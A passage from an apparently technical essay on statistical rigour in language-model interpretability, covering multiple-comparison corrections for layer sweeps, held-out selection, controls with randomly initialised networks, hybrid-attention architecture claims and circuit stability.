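A small correlation was enough to cause this. At the best layer for race with political ideology, the t-statistic (the average effect divided by its standard error) fell from 4.55 to 3.22. The average did not change, so its variance must have been about twice what the item-level calculation assumed. With 20 questions per pair, a correlation of $\rho = 0.05$ is enough to roughly double the variance.

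That best layer was layer 11, which Robbani had already chosen from a separate analysis of the model's activations. When layer 11 is tested as the one planned layer, the same 12 pairs give $p = 0.0020$, which also passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042 for the study's twelve planned tests. The data at layer 11 are the same in both calculations, and only the number of layers that could have been picked as the best differs. However, the effect is small in absolute terms, and the patching has been done on only one model.

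Robbani points out that more questions per pair would not have helped much, because the number of pairs is the limit. A common test for clustered data reverses the sign of whole clusters at random, and $k$ clusters have only $2^k$ sign patterns. With nine clusters, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/512 = 0.0020$, so no effect, however large, could pass a Bonferroni threshold for 32 layers.

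### Shuffling the whole sweep

Bonferroni is valid however the layers are related, but it is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers rise and fall together. A maximum-statistic test measures the effect of searching on the data themselves:

1. For every item and layer, record +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change.
2. Calculate $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ at each layer and keep the highest value, $T$.
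3. For each item, toss a coin. On tails, reverse the signs of that item at all 32 layers. If the items are clustered, toss one coin per cluster.
4. Recalculate all the layers and keep the new highest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a total of $K$ times, for instance 10,000. The p-value is the number of shuffles that reached at least $T$, plus one, divided by $K+1$.

Reversing an item's gains and losses at all layers together, rather than separately at each layer, preserves the correlations between layers, including those from the shared baseline. The method is exact only if, when the patches do nothing, every pattern of gains and losses across the layers is as likely as its reverse. With many items, it is a good approximation even without that condition.

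The division by $\sqrt{b+c}$ in step 2 matters because the layer with the largest raw effect may also be the noisiest. In Robbani's sweep, the layer with the largest average shift failed the item-level correction for three combinations of attributes. For two of these, a layer with a smaller but steadier shift passed.

The advantage over Bonferroni is not guaranteed. Robbani's corrected p-value of 0.066 is about what Bonferroni would have given, 32 times the uncorrected 0.0020. The correlations between layers brought no benefit with only 12 clusters and a t-statistic that varies a lot in such small samples.

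The same test works for searches much larger than a layer sweep. The analysis that pointed to layer 11 covered 1,089 locations in the model, 1,024 of them attention heads. At each location, Robbani correlated the distances between groups in the activations with the distances between their real survey answers. When the group labels were shuffled, the highest correlation among the 1,024 heads still averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the attributes. In one shuffle in twenty, it exceeded a limit that ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. A correlation of 0.3 at the best head would therefore have been within the range expected by chance, but the best heads in the real data exceeded the limit for all six combinations.

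Searches also grow when researchers compare two models and report the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with 32 layers have 1,024 pairs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for $M$ comparisons with typical noise $\sigma$ around a mean of $\mu$, the expected best score under chance is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The growth is slow, since going from 32 comparisons to 1,024 raises the second term by only 41%. But it means that deeper models can seem more similar because they offer more pairs. In simulations with unrelated random activations, the best score rose steadily as Gröger and colleagues increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

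Their correction shuffles one model's inputs, using the same order at every layer, and recalculates the best match after each shuffle. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best did not remove the inflation, because the selection happened after the correction. Calculating a sound p-value at every layer of a sweep and then reporting only the smallest is the same mistake.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to a well-known claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. The correction lowered the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure of overall geometry, but left it near 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on which inputs are near neighbours. Selection explains only part of the fall, because the correction also removes a bias from the width of the layers, and a correlation of 0.45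 is still a trend. Gröger and colleagues add that clustered inputs need shuffles that account for the clusters, as in Robbani's study.

### Choosing on one set and testing on another

Held-out selection avoids the correction by separating the search from the test:

1. Divide the items at random into a selection set and a test set, keeping each cluster together.
2. Run the sweep on the selection set and choose one layer. Write down the layer, the scorer and the expected direction of the effect.
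3. Run the unmodified model and the chosen layer on the test set, and apply McNemar's test with a threshold of 0.05.

Going back for a different layer after a disappointing test turns the test set into a second selection set.

To detect a true gain of two points when 6% of marks change, the test set must have about 1,200 items. With another 1,200 for selecting the layer, the total is 2,400, the same as with a Bonferroni correction. But only the selection items have to be tested at all 32 layers, so the experiment takes 42,000 model runs instead of 79,200. The disadvantage is that the selection set may lead to the wrong layer being chosen.

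The test set also gives a fair estimate of the effect's size, which a corrected p-value does not. For age combined with party, Robbani's best head had a correlation of 0.74 on the data used to select it and 0.59 to 0.63 on held-out data. For race combined with religion, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

Repeated splitting can also show how consistently the same location is selected. For religion combined with party, one head ranked first among the 1,024 in 87 of 200 random splits, while for race combined with religion, no head ranked first in more than 22. A paper could report an effect for race combined with religion, but it would have little basis for naming a specific head.

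A significant result at layer 18 and none at layer 17 does not show that the two layers differ. The direct test is to count the items that are right at only one of them. Jiang (2026) notes in *Refit the Probe* that when a probe is at its ceiling on several layers, those layers tie for best. Which layer is then ablated depends on how the program breaks the tie.

Hou and colleagues compared the main methods in a simulation with real electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from 20 people. They searched over 9 combinations of electrodes and time windows for one brain response and 12 for another. They shuffled the condition labels to measure false positives, and added artificial effects of three sizes to measure power. The table gives the percentage of simulations with a significant result.

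| True effect | One analysis fixed in advance | Smallest p-value, uncorrected | Bonferroni | Maximum statistic | Held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 5.0 | 16.5 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Small | 20.6 | 56.9 | 23.9 | 36.1 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 47.2 | 95.2 | 82.2 | 89.9 | 67.9 |
| Large | 67.9 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 95.2 |

Uncorrected searching tripled the false-positive rate. With 9 or 12 independent candidates, the rate would have risen to roughly 40%, so the candidates must have been strongly correlated and behaved like three or four independent ones. This correlation also made the Bonferroni correction too strict, with a false-positive rate of 2.0%. A sweep over 32 layers has more candidates, and its false-positive rate depends on how similar the layers are.

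The maximum-statistic test found more real effects than Bonferroni or held-out selection at every size, because it used all the data without overcorrecting. Hou and colleagues prefer it when the full search is on record and can be repeated. It corrects only for the choices included in the shuffles, so held-out data are safer if the experimenter also tried several prompts and scorers without recording them. The planned analysis did poorly even for large effects because the simulation varied which layer had the effect, and testing layer 11 doesn't help detect an effect at layer 20.

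### When the claim is about many layers

Bonferroni and the maximum-statistic test limit the chance of even one false positive. That is the right aim for a claim about a single special layer. A researcher who wants a list of layers for further study may accept a few mistakes, and can control the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives on the list. The standard method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, has three steps:

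1. Calculate a p-value for every layer and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest of the 32 values with $0.05k/32$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is at or below this limit, and put the $k$ layers with the smallest p-values on the list.

In a hypothetical sweep, the six smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.03. Their respective limits are 0.0016, 0.0031, 0.0047, 0.0063, 0.0078 and 0.0094, so the first five layers pass. Bonferroni would keep only the first. If the five layers are neighbours, they support a claim about a region of the model better than the single layer would.

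The 5% is an average over many experiments, so it doesn't mean that each layer on the list has a 95% chance of being real. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. Sharing a baseline across layers tends to put false positives in the same sweep. Most sweeps of inactive layers would produce an empty list, but one with a baseline that happened to score low could produce a long one.

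### Looking at the results before the end

An experimenter who stops when the score looks good is also selecting. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives about 14% false positives, even with a single layer. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes anytime-valid intervals for patching experiments. The experimenter updates the interval after every item, and with 95% probability all the intervals contain the true average at once, so the experimenter can stop at any time.

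The simplest version uses only the fact that each score lies between 0 and 1. After $n$ items its half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

where the $\delta_n$ are shares of the 5% error allowance that add up to 5% over all sample sizes. The intervals are wide because they allow for the noisiest possible scores. A second version adapts to the variance in the data. Asiaee tested both on a group of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Patching these heads restored an average of 97% of the normal behaviour. After 2,000 prompts, the half-width was about 7 points for the simple version and 0.5 points for the adaptive one. Showing that recovery was at least 90% took 1,875 prompts with the first and 102 with the second.

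Both versions need a bounded score, so Asiaee clips recovery, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In a layer sweep, this can make noise look like an effect. If a patch does nothing but its recovery on individual prompts scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, setting the negative values to 0 raises the average to 0.04. A noisier layer would have a higher average, and the interval would be valid for the average clipped score, not for average recovery. Counting gains and losses avoids this, because their difference is bounded without clipping.

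Anytime-valid intervals correct for repeated looks at the data but not for the number of layers. Asiaee recommends dividing the error allowance among the layers or using a false-discovery method designed for continuous monitoring. Dividing a 5% allowance among 32 layers would require a confidence level of 99.84% for each interval.

### A gain of 1.17 points

*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) provides a small effect to test. In a pilot study, Pan, Wu and colleagues looked for the most active MLP units, or neurons, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro. They then multiplied the activations of the top 100 neurons in a layer by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2. They used 70% of each subject's questions to find the neurons, 10% to choose layers and 20% for the final test.

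On the 10% set, steering a single layer improved accuracy for 21 of the model's 36 layers. Layer 18 gave the largest gain, 1.17 percentage points. On the final test, steering all 21 layers together raised accuracy from 31.56% to 32.92%, a gain of 1.36 points.

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the 10% set has about 1,200, and the gain at layer 18 is a net 14 questions. The Bonferroni threshold for 36 layers is p = 0.0014. A net gain of 14 passes it only if at most 18 questions (1.5%) changed between right and wrong, with 16 gained and two lost. If 6% changed, the p-value would be about 0.13 before correction. At that rate, even if none of the 36 layers had a real effect, the best one would gain between 1.1 and 1.5 points on average, depending on how much of the noise the layers share.

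The count of 21 positive layers adds very little evidence of an effect. If none of the 36 layers had an effect and the baseline score were as noisy as the layers' scores, 21 or more layers would still beat the baseline 43% of the time.

The final test is much better evidence, because Pan and colleagues chose the layers using other questions. The published percentages correspond to a rise from 764 to 797 correct answers out of 2,421 test questions. This net gain of 33 is significant at the 5% level if grades changed on no more than about 11% of the questions. That is plausible, but steering 21 layers at once could change more. Checking this requires the number of questions that went from wrong to right and the number that went from right to wrong. The test also doesn't measure the effect of steering layer 18 alone.

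Converting the scores back to whole numbers of questions also shows where the gain came from. Chemistry gained 12 correct answers, engineering 10 and physics 8, while the other eleven subjects together gained 3. In chemistry the unmodified model scored only 12.8%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. To test whether steering would help in other subjects too, the 14 subjects should be the units of analysis. A test that flips the signs of the subjects' gains in every possible combination gives $p = 0.11$. The test on individual questions is appropriate if the claim is only about these 14 subjects.

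Two other results in the paper help to judge the effect. The unmodified model scores 31.43% elsewhere, three questions fewer, which may give a rough idea of the noise floor. The same fixed steering gained 0.45 points, or about 11 questions, on the larger Qwen3-8B.

Pan and colleagues also steered all 36 layers together, and accuracy fell to 29.41%. They take the contrast with the 21 selected layers as evidence that the choice of layers matters. But steering fewer layers might do less damage whichever layers they are. Steering 21 randomly chosen layers would help distinguish the two explanations. Pan and colleagues ran the pilot only to motivate a trained steering method. That method gained 6.9 points on the same model, and this result does not depend on layer 18.

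### What to report

Asiaee's checklist for patching experiments asks for the populations of prompts and interventions, the exact score, an interval, the way the experimenter sampled, and either a correction for multiple comparisons or a plain statement that there is none. For a layer sweep scored item by item, a short standard could be:

- the number of layers, strengths, positions, prompts and scorers tried, including those that do not appear in the final plot
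- the number of items, how they fall into clusters, and which items served to choose the layer
- the gained and lost items at every layer, and the same counts for two runs of the unmodified model
- whether the layer was fixed in advance, and if so, on what evidence
- an exact paired p-value for a planned layer, or a maximum-statistic p-value for the best layer, with clusters as the units
- the size of the effect on items that played no part in choosing the layer, with an interval
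- the rule for when to stop collecting data

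## When does a layer pattern support a claim about architecture?

If the scorer is accurate and an effect passes a test that corrects for the number of layers tried, the pattern is real, but its cause is still unknown. Depth, training data, random starting weights and the method of measurement can all shape a layer curve. An architectural claim needs evidence that the pattern comes from how the model is built rather than from one of these factors.

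Hybrid models make a good test case because their layers differ by design. In full attention, each token can draw directly on every earlier token. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that for a text of 32,000 tokens, a full-attention layer with 32 heads stores 512 MiB, while a layer of Gated DeltaNet, the paper's form of linear attention, stores about 1 MiB. Two such different layers are unlikely to do exactly the same work, but a layer curve can easily suggest a difference where there is none.

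### A pattern that repeats every four layers

A hypothetical hybrid model has 32 layers, arranged as three linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer, repeated eight times. Layers 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 32 therefore use full attention. An experimenter scores every layer and finds that these eight have a higher average score than the other 24.

One way to test this is to slide the labels along the curve. Moving them back by one layer compares layers 3, 7, 11 and so on with the rest, and moving them by four restores the original labels. There are only four alignments, so the p-value is 1/4 even if the true alignment gives the largest difference. The same limit would apply to a model with a hundred of these four-layer blocks, because it would still have only four alignments.

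Other shuffles allow smaller p-values but require stronger assumptions. If the experimenter randomly labels one layer in each block as the full-attention layer, there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.000015. This test assumes that, if layer type has no effect, each of the four positions in a block is equally likely to have the highest score.

A curve that rises with depth violates that assumption. If the score at layer $\ell$ is $a + b\ell$ with $b > 0$, the fourth layer scores highest in every block and exceeds the average of the other three by $2b$. With a rise of half a point per layer, the full-attention layers score one point higher on average and rank first in all eight blocks, so the test gives its smallest possible p-value even though layer type has no effect. On a falling curve, they would rank last in every block. On a curve that rises to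 the middle and then falls, they would rank first in the early blocks and last in the late ones.

### Comparing each layer with its neighbours

The remedy is to compare each full-attention layer with the layers on both sides of it:

$$D_\ell = y_\ell - \frac{y_{\ell-1} + y_{\ell+1}}{2},$$

where $y_\ell$ is the score at layer $\ell$. On a straight line $D_\ell$ is zero, whatever the slope. Subtracting the neighbours also removes any error in a baseline that all layers share. Layer 32 has no later neighbour, which leaves seven differences. If all seven are positive, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 0.016$.

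In the invented sweep with 200 questions, the part of the random error that differed between layers was about 1.2 points. If those errors are independent, the average of seven differences has a standard error of 0.56 points. An effect of layer type would have to be about 1.6 points for the experiment to detect it 80% of the time.

$D_\ell$ is not exactly zero where the curve bends. Near the top of a smooth hump, for example, every layer scores slightly above the average of its neighbours. It is therefore useful to compare $D_\ell$ at the full-attention layers with its values at the linear-attention layers. If each full-attention layer scores $e$ points above an otherwise straight curve, $D_\ell$ is $e$ at that layer, $-e/2$ at the layers just before and after it, and zero at the linear-attention layer midway between two full-attention layers.

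The method works less well when nearby layers are similar. Suppose a probe reads the residual stream, and each full-attention layer adds information that later layers keep. Accuracy then steps up at layer 4 and stays up at layer 5, so $D_4$ shows only half of the step. For such a curve, it is better to compare the gain at each layer, $y_\ell - y_{\ell-1}$, with the gains just before and after it.

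Sweeps over blocks of layers can hide the effect of layer type. In Qwen3.5-9B, any four neighbouring layers include exactly one full-attention layer, so a sweep that changes four layers at a time never varies the mix of types. The developer's test of this model used blocks of four because blocks of three had crashed while loading. The differences between those blocks were therefore not caused by the number of full-attention layers in them.

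Every full-attention layer is also the fourth in its block, so even a clean result from comparing layers within this model cannot fully separate the effect of a layer's type from the effect of its position in the block.

Comparing two tasks can help show whether a layer's effect comes from its type or its position. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to recall one bit from a list. With 128 bits, a model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers was right about 68% of the time, while a transformer remained nearly perfect. The transformer did worse on tasks that require tracking a changing state. If ablating full-attention layers harms recall much more than state tracking, and ablating their neighbours does not, position alone becomes a less likely explanation.

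### A pair of matched models

Matched models provide stronger evidence because they have the same depths but different types of layer at some of them. Subtracting one model's curve from the other's removes any depth trend they share. Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid as a counterpart to Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and call the comparison largely clean.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
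|---|---|---|
| Three layers in every four | Sliding-window attention | Gated DeltaNet |
| The remaining layer | Full attention | Full attention |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 30 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 3,840 |
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Pretraining data mix | Olmo 3 7B mix | Olmo 3 32B mix |
| Learning-rate schedule | Piecewise | Cosine |
| Adaptation to long texts | YaRN | DroPE |

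Given the first two rows, the pair can test only the effect of putting DeltaNet where Olmo 3 has sliding-window attention, which reaches back over a fixed number of tokens. Both models have full attention in the same places, so a peak at every fourth layer in both would show that DeltaNet is not needed for the pattern, but not whether full attention or position in the block causes it.

The sliding window is 4,096 tokens long in the configuration that Merrill and colleagues use for their memory comparison. On a shorter prompt, the window covers the whole text, so both types of attention layer in Olmo 3 can attend to the same tokens. A repeating pattern across layers on short arithmetic questions would therefore have to come from something other than window size, such as differences the layers acquired in training.

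The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for a layer comparison. Attention layers commonly use a rotary encoding to mark how far apart two tokens are. DroPE removes this encoding late in training, while YaRN only adjusts it. Either change acts directly on the full-attention layers of a hybrid, so it could produce its own pattern that repeats every four layers.

The choice also affects overall scores. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. When Merrill and colleagues used YaRN for both, the hybrid scored 76.9, so its lead fell from 14.1 to 6.0 points. A layer comparison should use the YaRN version or checkpoints from before this step.

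The models also differ in ability. At the end of pretraining, Olmo Hybrid scored 35.7% on MMLU-Pro and Olmo 3 scored 31.2%. An experimenter could compare checkpoints with equal accuracy, but those would differ in how much text they were trained on, since Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on the older MMLU benchmark with 49% fewer tokens.

Moving the full-attention layers would better test whether their type causes the peaks. Merrill and colleagues trained small models at seven sizes, from 60 million to one billion parameters, with identical data and optimiser settings. Some had one DeltaNet layer for every full-attention layer, and others had three or seven. If full attention causes the peaks, they should appear at every second, fourth or eighth layer respectively. Peaks at every fourth layer in all of these models would rule out full attention as the cause. Another version had most of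 its full-attention layers in the middle, where they should produce a broad plateau if they cause the peaks.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) covers a wider range of ratios, from three to 24 linear-attention layers per full-attention layer, with other factors fixed. Both sets of models were used to compare overall performance, so the layer experiments would be new work.

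A single matched pair still cannot show that the architecture caused the difference, because two training runs of the same architecture can also differ. In a permutation test with whole models as the units of analysis, one model of each kind allows only two ways to assign the architecture labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.5. Three separately trained models of each kind allow 20 assignments, which lowers the minimum to 0.05.

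Results from Olmo Hybrid may not carry over to other hybrids. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that Qwen3-Next combines DeltaNet with gated attention, while Olmo Hybrid uses ordinary multi-head attention. Olmo Hybrid also uses a variant of Gated DeltaNet that the Qwen models do not.

### Randomly initialised networks

In a 2009 study, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some places in the salmon's brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a similar check on language models by repeating the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights.

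One experiment trained probes to predict whether film reviews were positive from the average activation for each sentence in BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer. But no layer's results differed significantly from those of 100 randomly re-initialised copies of the model, although the trained model's advantage tended to grow in later layers.

A random network can do this well because each word still has its own vector, so a probe can rely on words such as "dreadful". With 1,000 sentences, the accuracy has a standard error of more than one point, so the experiment could have missed a small contribution from training.

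A second experiment predicted each word's part of speech. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, the only ones significantly better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because the comparison shows only that a probe gets little more from them than from the same words passed through random layers.

In its third experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. This time the control kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings. Even if the trained curve had stayed flat at 45%, its lead over the control would therefore have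 grown with depth from zero to seven points.

The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 networks, the smallest possible value is $1/101 = 0.0099$. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers lowers the significance threshold to 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. The experimenter can avoid the correction by comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network, as in a maximum-statistic test.

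In a hybrid model, comparing the curve with that of a random network tests whether peaks at every fourth layer depend on training. If the random network has the same peaks, they do not depend on anything the model learned, which would count against a claim that training gave the full-attention layers a special role. The peaks could still be a true effect of the architecture, since the two layer types transform their inputs differently even with random weights.

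Random networks are useful controls mainly for probes. A random network answers practically no arithmetic questions correctly, so it cannot show how many items a patch would gain or lose by chance. The paper suggests other controls, including partly trained checkpoints, networks with only some layers randomised, and random rotations of the activations. Random rotations would not work for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can undo a rotation by rotating its own weights and would score the same as on the real data.

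### The BERT pipeline

An older dispute about BERT shows how hard it is to infer the order of processing from probe results. Traditional language software worked in steps, first labelling parts of speech, then parsing the sentence, and later identifying who did what and which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick reported that BERT's layers followed roughly the same order.

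One of their measures came from a probe that reads a weighted mixture of all layers. If $w_\ell$ is the weight on layer $\ell$ and the weights sum to 1, the task's average position is

$$\bar\ell = \sum_\ell \ell\, w_\ell.$$

The average layer can place one task before another even when the layers they use overlap. In an invented example, one task has half its weight on layer 2 and half on layer 10, and another has all its weight on layer 7. The first has an average of 6 and seems to come earlier, although half its weight lies after layer 7. Tenney and co-authors also measured how much the probe's score improved with access to each further layer, but summarising those improvements as an average layer can hide the same overlap.

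Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence in 2022 and found no conclusive support for such a clean separation by layer. They introduced a probe that also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and with it they found stronger regularities than those based on layers alone. They concluded only that depth may be a poor way to describe BERT's structure, and did not rule out a connection between that structure and linguistics.

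The part-of-speech peak in the middle layers remained after comparison with random networks, but a large share of the accuracy at every layer did not depend on training, which is another reason for caution. A pipeline claim would also need a similar control for each later task, and the order of the tasks would have to hold across training runs.

### Circuits found on resampled data

A claim about a special layer sometimes rests on a circuit, which is a small set of connections between components that seems to carry out a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested how often the same procedure finds the same circuit, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks, such as predicting a verb that agrees with its subject.

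Overlap between two circuits was measured with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections they share by the number found in at least one of them. The circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
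| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share 72% of their connections. This is far from random, but 28% of the connections in a published circuit might be different if the experimenter had drawn the prompts again. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an index of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable. They did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, so the last row of the table is not fully comparable with the others.

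Changing the settings had a larger effect. Seven versions of the procedure were run on each task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and the resulting circuits were compared with the most typical one. In a task about predicting a later year, one version had an overlap of only 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so they must have shared three. In a task about completing a sentence with the right name, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared connection between circuits of nine and six. One more shared connection would have raised the second overlap to 0.15, which is still small.

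Part of the variation arises because a connection's effect differs between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of the exact effect across prompts was often about half the average. That alone need not make a circuit unstable, because the mean over 100 independent prompts would have a standard error of 5% of the average effect. The common approximations are noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeds the average. The procedure then keeps only the strongest connections, so small changes near the cut-off can add or remove many of them.

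These results do not directly refute a claim about layers, since two circuits that share no connections could still lie in the same layers. To support such a claim, an experimenter should count the connections at each layer in every resampled circuit. If most connections lie in layers 10–14 each time, the region is stable even if the specific connections change.

### Other training runs and other model families

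Repeating an experiment on models that differ only in their random seed shows which parts of a pattern the architecture and data determine. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, but their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. An experimenter with only one seed might have reported that this architecture handles the preceding token in layer 3, and a second training run could have contradicted that. The presence of these heads appears to generalise much better than their layer number. Even this generalisation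 covers only where the heads direct their attention, because Trott did not measure what they contribute to the output.

Layer patterns vary more between model families. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva et al., ACL 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The relationship between layer and steering effect varied widely between families, and many models did not improve at all. A layer that works well for steering one model is therefore only a starting point for a search in another.

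Agreement between families is better evidence than agreement between models of one family, because models in a family often share data, layout and training methods. Layer numbers need converting to relative depth first, since layer 16 is halfway through a model with 32 layers but a third of the way through one with 48. The claim must also be specific enough that results could contradict it. If a peak were equally likely at any depth, the probability of it falling in the middle third in all four families tested would be $1/81$. Such agreement would be fairly strong evidence if the experimenter had chosen the middle third beforehand.

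An experiment's method can make different models look alike. For example, some patching curves have to fall from 1 to 0. Similarly, an intervention that damages the first and last layers of most models will tend to work best in the middle layers. Agreement across model families can show that the models share a mechanism only if the experiment could have produced a different curve.

### Claims about one model

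A pattern that appears in only one model can still be a true fact about that model. Trott borrows terms from psychology to distinguish idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general rules. A failure to replicate the pattern in another model family counts against a general rule but not against a description of the first model.

Such descriptions can be useful. Someone who steers or edits a widely used model needs to know which layer works in that model, whether or not the same layer works elsewhere. Robbani's result for layer 11 of Mistral-7B is one such description. It could be correct even if no other model has a similar layer, though it would be weak evidence about transformers in general.

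Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon make generalisation unnecessary, because researchers could simply analyse each new model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models similar to make sense of the results. This is a good reason to look for general rules, but it does not make a careful description of one model less accurate.

A claim about one model should name the checkpoint, because later training can change the pattern. The released version of Olmo Hybrid, for example, lost its rotary position encoding in the last stage of base training. A pattern found at its full-attention layers might be absent from a checkpoint saved just before that stage, even though both have the same sequence of layers.
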